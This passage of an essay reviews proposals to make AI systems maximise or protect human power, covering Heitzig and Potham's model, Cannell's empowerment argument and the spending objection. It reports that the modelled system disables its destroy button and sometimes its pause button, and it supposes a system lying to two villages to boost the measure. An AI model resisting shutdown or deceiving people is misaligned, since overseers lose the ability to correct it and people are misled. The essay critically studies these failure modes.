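The system would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes with long menus. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. With ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 options, which is still long, since the person would pick the wrong option 47% of the time. A higher ζ would shorten the menu.

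It would also ask people to confirm irreversible orders before obeying, as in the earlier example of a person who sometimes gives the wrong order. The system in that example considers only the person's power at the moment of the order. A system that also considers later power has a further reason to delay, because obeying an irreversible order ends the person's chance to change their mind.

The system would make binding commitments about its own future behaviour if it could. People who know what a machine will do can plan around it and so achieve more of their goals. In the eight-outcome example, a commitment to comply that the machines could not break would also raise guaranteed human power from 1 bit to 3.

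The results on switching the system off are less reassuring. For most settings in the model, the system leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy the system. Each working button adds one bit to people's power, because they can choose whether to use it. But pausing the system takes away its help for a while, and destroying it takes that help away for good.

The system will also disable the pause button if it expects people to press it too often. When people have 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it, and the system's discount factor is 0.99, it disables the button if it expects the chance of a press to exceed about one in eleven per step. If people would lose 20 bits without its help, the limit would be about one in twenty by Heitzig and Potham's approximation. In this model, the system therefore tolerates less frequent pausing when people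 depend on it more.

Heitzig and Potham concede other side effects. The system might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It might also mislead people about each other. Suppose two villages would each help to build a dam if they expected the other to help, but neither expects it. The system could falsely tell each village that the other had already agreed. Both would then help, and the measure would rise. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase aggregate human power. That defence depends on the measure being right. People who discovered the lie might also stop believing the system, which would leave them less able to coordinate.

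They suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and what the system predicts. To discourage dependence, they would make the system plan as though it might break down, or start working against people, at some small rate. The table of stages shows why this could help. If the machines are certain to comply, people who have kept their skills and people who have lost half of them both have 3 bits, so the system has no reason to preserve the skills. If the machines comply only 90% of the time, people who have kept their skills have 2.86 bits and people who have lost half have 2.78, so the system has a small reason to preserve them.

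All these behaviours follow from assumptions about very simple worlds, and some, such as misleading the villages, are hypotheses without a formal derivation. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach. They worry, for example, that a system could adopt a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour and so engage in wishful thinking about how much power people have.

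### Cannell's case for empowerment and the problem of spending

Cannell makes the stronger claim that empowering people is nearly all a safe AI system has to do. He argues that people's values are hard to teach to a machine because they are complex and change over time. But people with very different long-term goals want much the same means, such as health, knowledge, wealth and time. A system that secured those means would serve almost any goal without knowing which one a person had.

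He adds that a selfish AI system would pursue the same means for itself. Both kinds of system need a model of the world that includes themselves and others, and they differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximise. Technical progress on one would therefore help with the other. He accepts that people could not easily tell from a system's words and actions which kind they had built, because both would begin by gathering knowledge and resources. He hopes that tests in simulated worlds and tools for inspecting a system's internal workings would reveal the difference.

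As early evidence, Cannell cites experiments in which Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the number of states that another agent could reach. Without knowing the other agent's goal, the assistant opened a door for it and moved out of its way. When the assistant's planning horizon was shorter, it instead blocked the agent's path to a reward at the end of a tunnel, because a tunnel offers few options.

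The tunnel points to the main objection, which a commenter on the essay credits to Charlie Steiner. A system that maximised someone's empowerment would favour their accumulating resources and never spending them. Suppose Ana has savings that could buy any one of eight things. She has 3 bits of power before she buys and 0 bits afterwards, however much she wanted what she bought. The system might also change Ana into someone who enjoys saving. The commenter asks how the formula would distinguish between two systems that both leave a person with more resources from Tuesday on, if one spends Monday earning money for the person and the other spends it making the person hungrier for power.

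Cannell agrees that a long-term view favours saving and investing over spending. He proposes using empowerment for the long term and learned human values for the short term, or choosing a discount rate that matches people's own. He thinks a very capable system would have little reason to change people's characters, since it could produce wealth for them more effectively itself. He also accepts that optimising only for empowerment may eventually remove some human values, though not most of them.

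The reply answers part of the objection, since learned values could lead the system to let Ana buy dinner. But people also make large and permanent choices, such as having children, founding a community or giving away a fortune, and these long-term goals use up resources. Cannell holds that the values that conflict most with empowerment are also the most likely to change over time. The commenter replies that those values determine what sort of future people end up with. If the commenter is right, the exceptions implied by "almost" in the essay's title include much of what people want power for.

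Heitzig and Potham's measure is less prone to the problem because it counts how likely people are to attain their goals. If a system never let Ana buy anything, she could not attain her goals of owning the things she wants to buy, so her measured power would be low from the start. But her measured power also falls once she has bought something, so a system that looks far ahead would still have some reason to postpone the purchase.

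### Yardstick, constraint and target

People could use a measure of human power in three ways, and an error in the measure does more damage in some uses than in others.

When the measure is used only as a yardstick, people might calculate it before and after an event, or use it to compare two policies. If it omits something important, they may draw a wrong conclusion, but no machine is searching for ways to exploit the omission. They can also look at several measures at once and ask why the results differ.

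When the measure is used as a target, it determines what a powerful system tries to bring about. Heitzig and Potham expect their formulas almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and that a system which maximised them fully could drive those aspects to undesirable levels. They therefore propose soft maximisation, in which the system favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the highest. This limits the damage from a flawed measure, but the system sometimes chooses actions that really are worse. Cannell is less worried, because he thinks the best long-term plans for most goals pass through the same empowered states. The robot that locked the doors and turned on the useless switches is a counterexample to his view for the standard formula, at least over the few steps the example covers.

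The measure can serve as a constraint that rules out some actions while the system pursues another aim, such as helping its user. Heitzig and Potham describe a version that permits an action only if its expected long-term result is at least as good as keeping aggregate power at its present level forever. A constraint gives the system no reason to pursue ever higher scores, so it avoids the worst effects of a target. The constraint can still fail if the system finds actions that harm people in ways the measure doesn't register. It can also be impossible to satisfy. If a drought will reduce everyone's power whatever the system does, the constraint permits no action, and the designers need a second rule, such as choosing the action with the smallest loss.

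A constraint also has to specify which kind of power must not fall. In the table of stages, a constraint on total power would allow every step. A constraint on conditional human power would forbid only the last step, when the machines stop responding and may no longer follow any constraint. A constraint on guaranteed human power would forbid the step before that, when people forget how to manage without the machines. This is the most protective of the three, but it would also stop people from replacing celestial navigation with satellite receivers, unless they could exempt skills they were content to lose.
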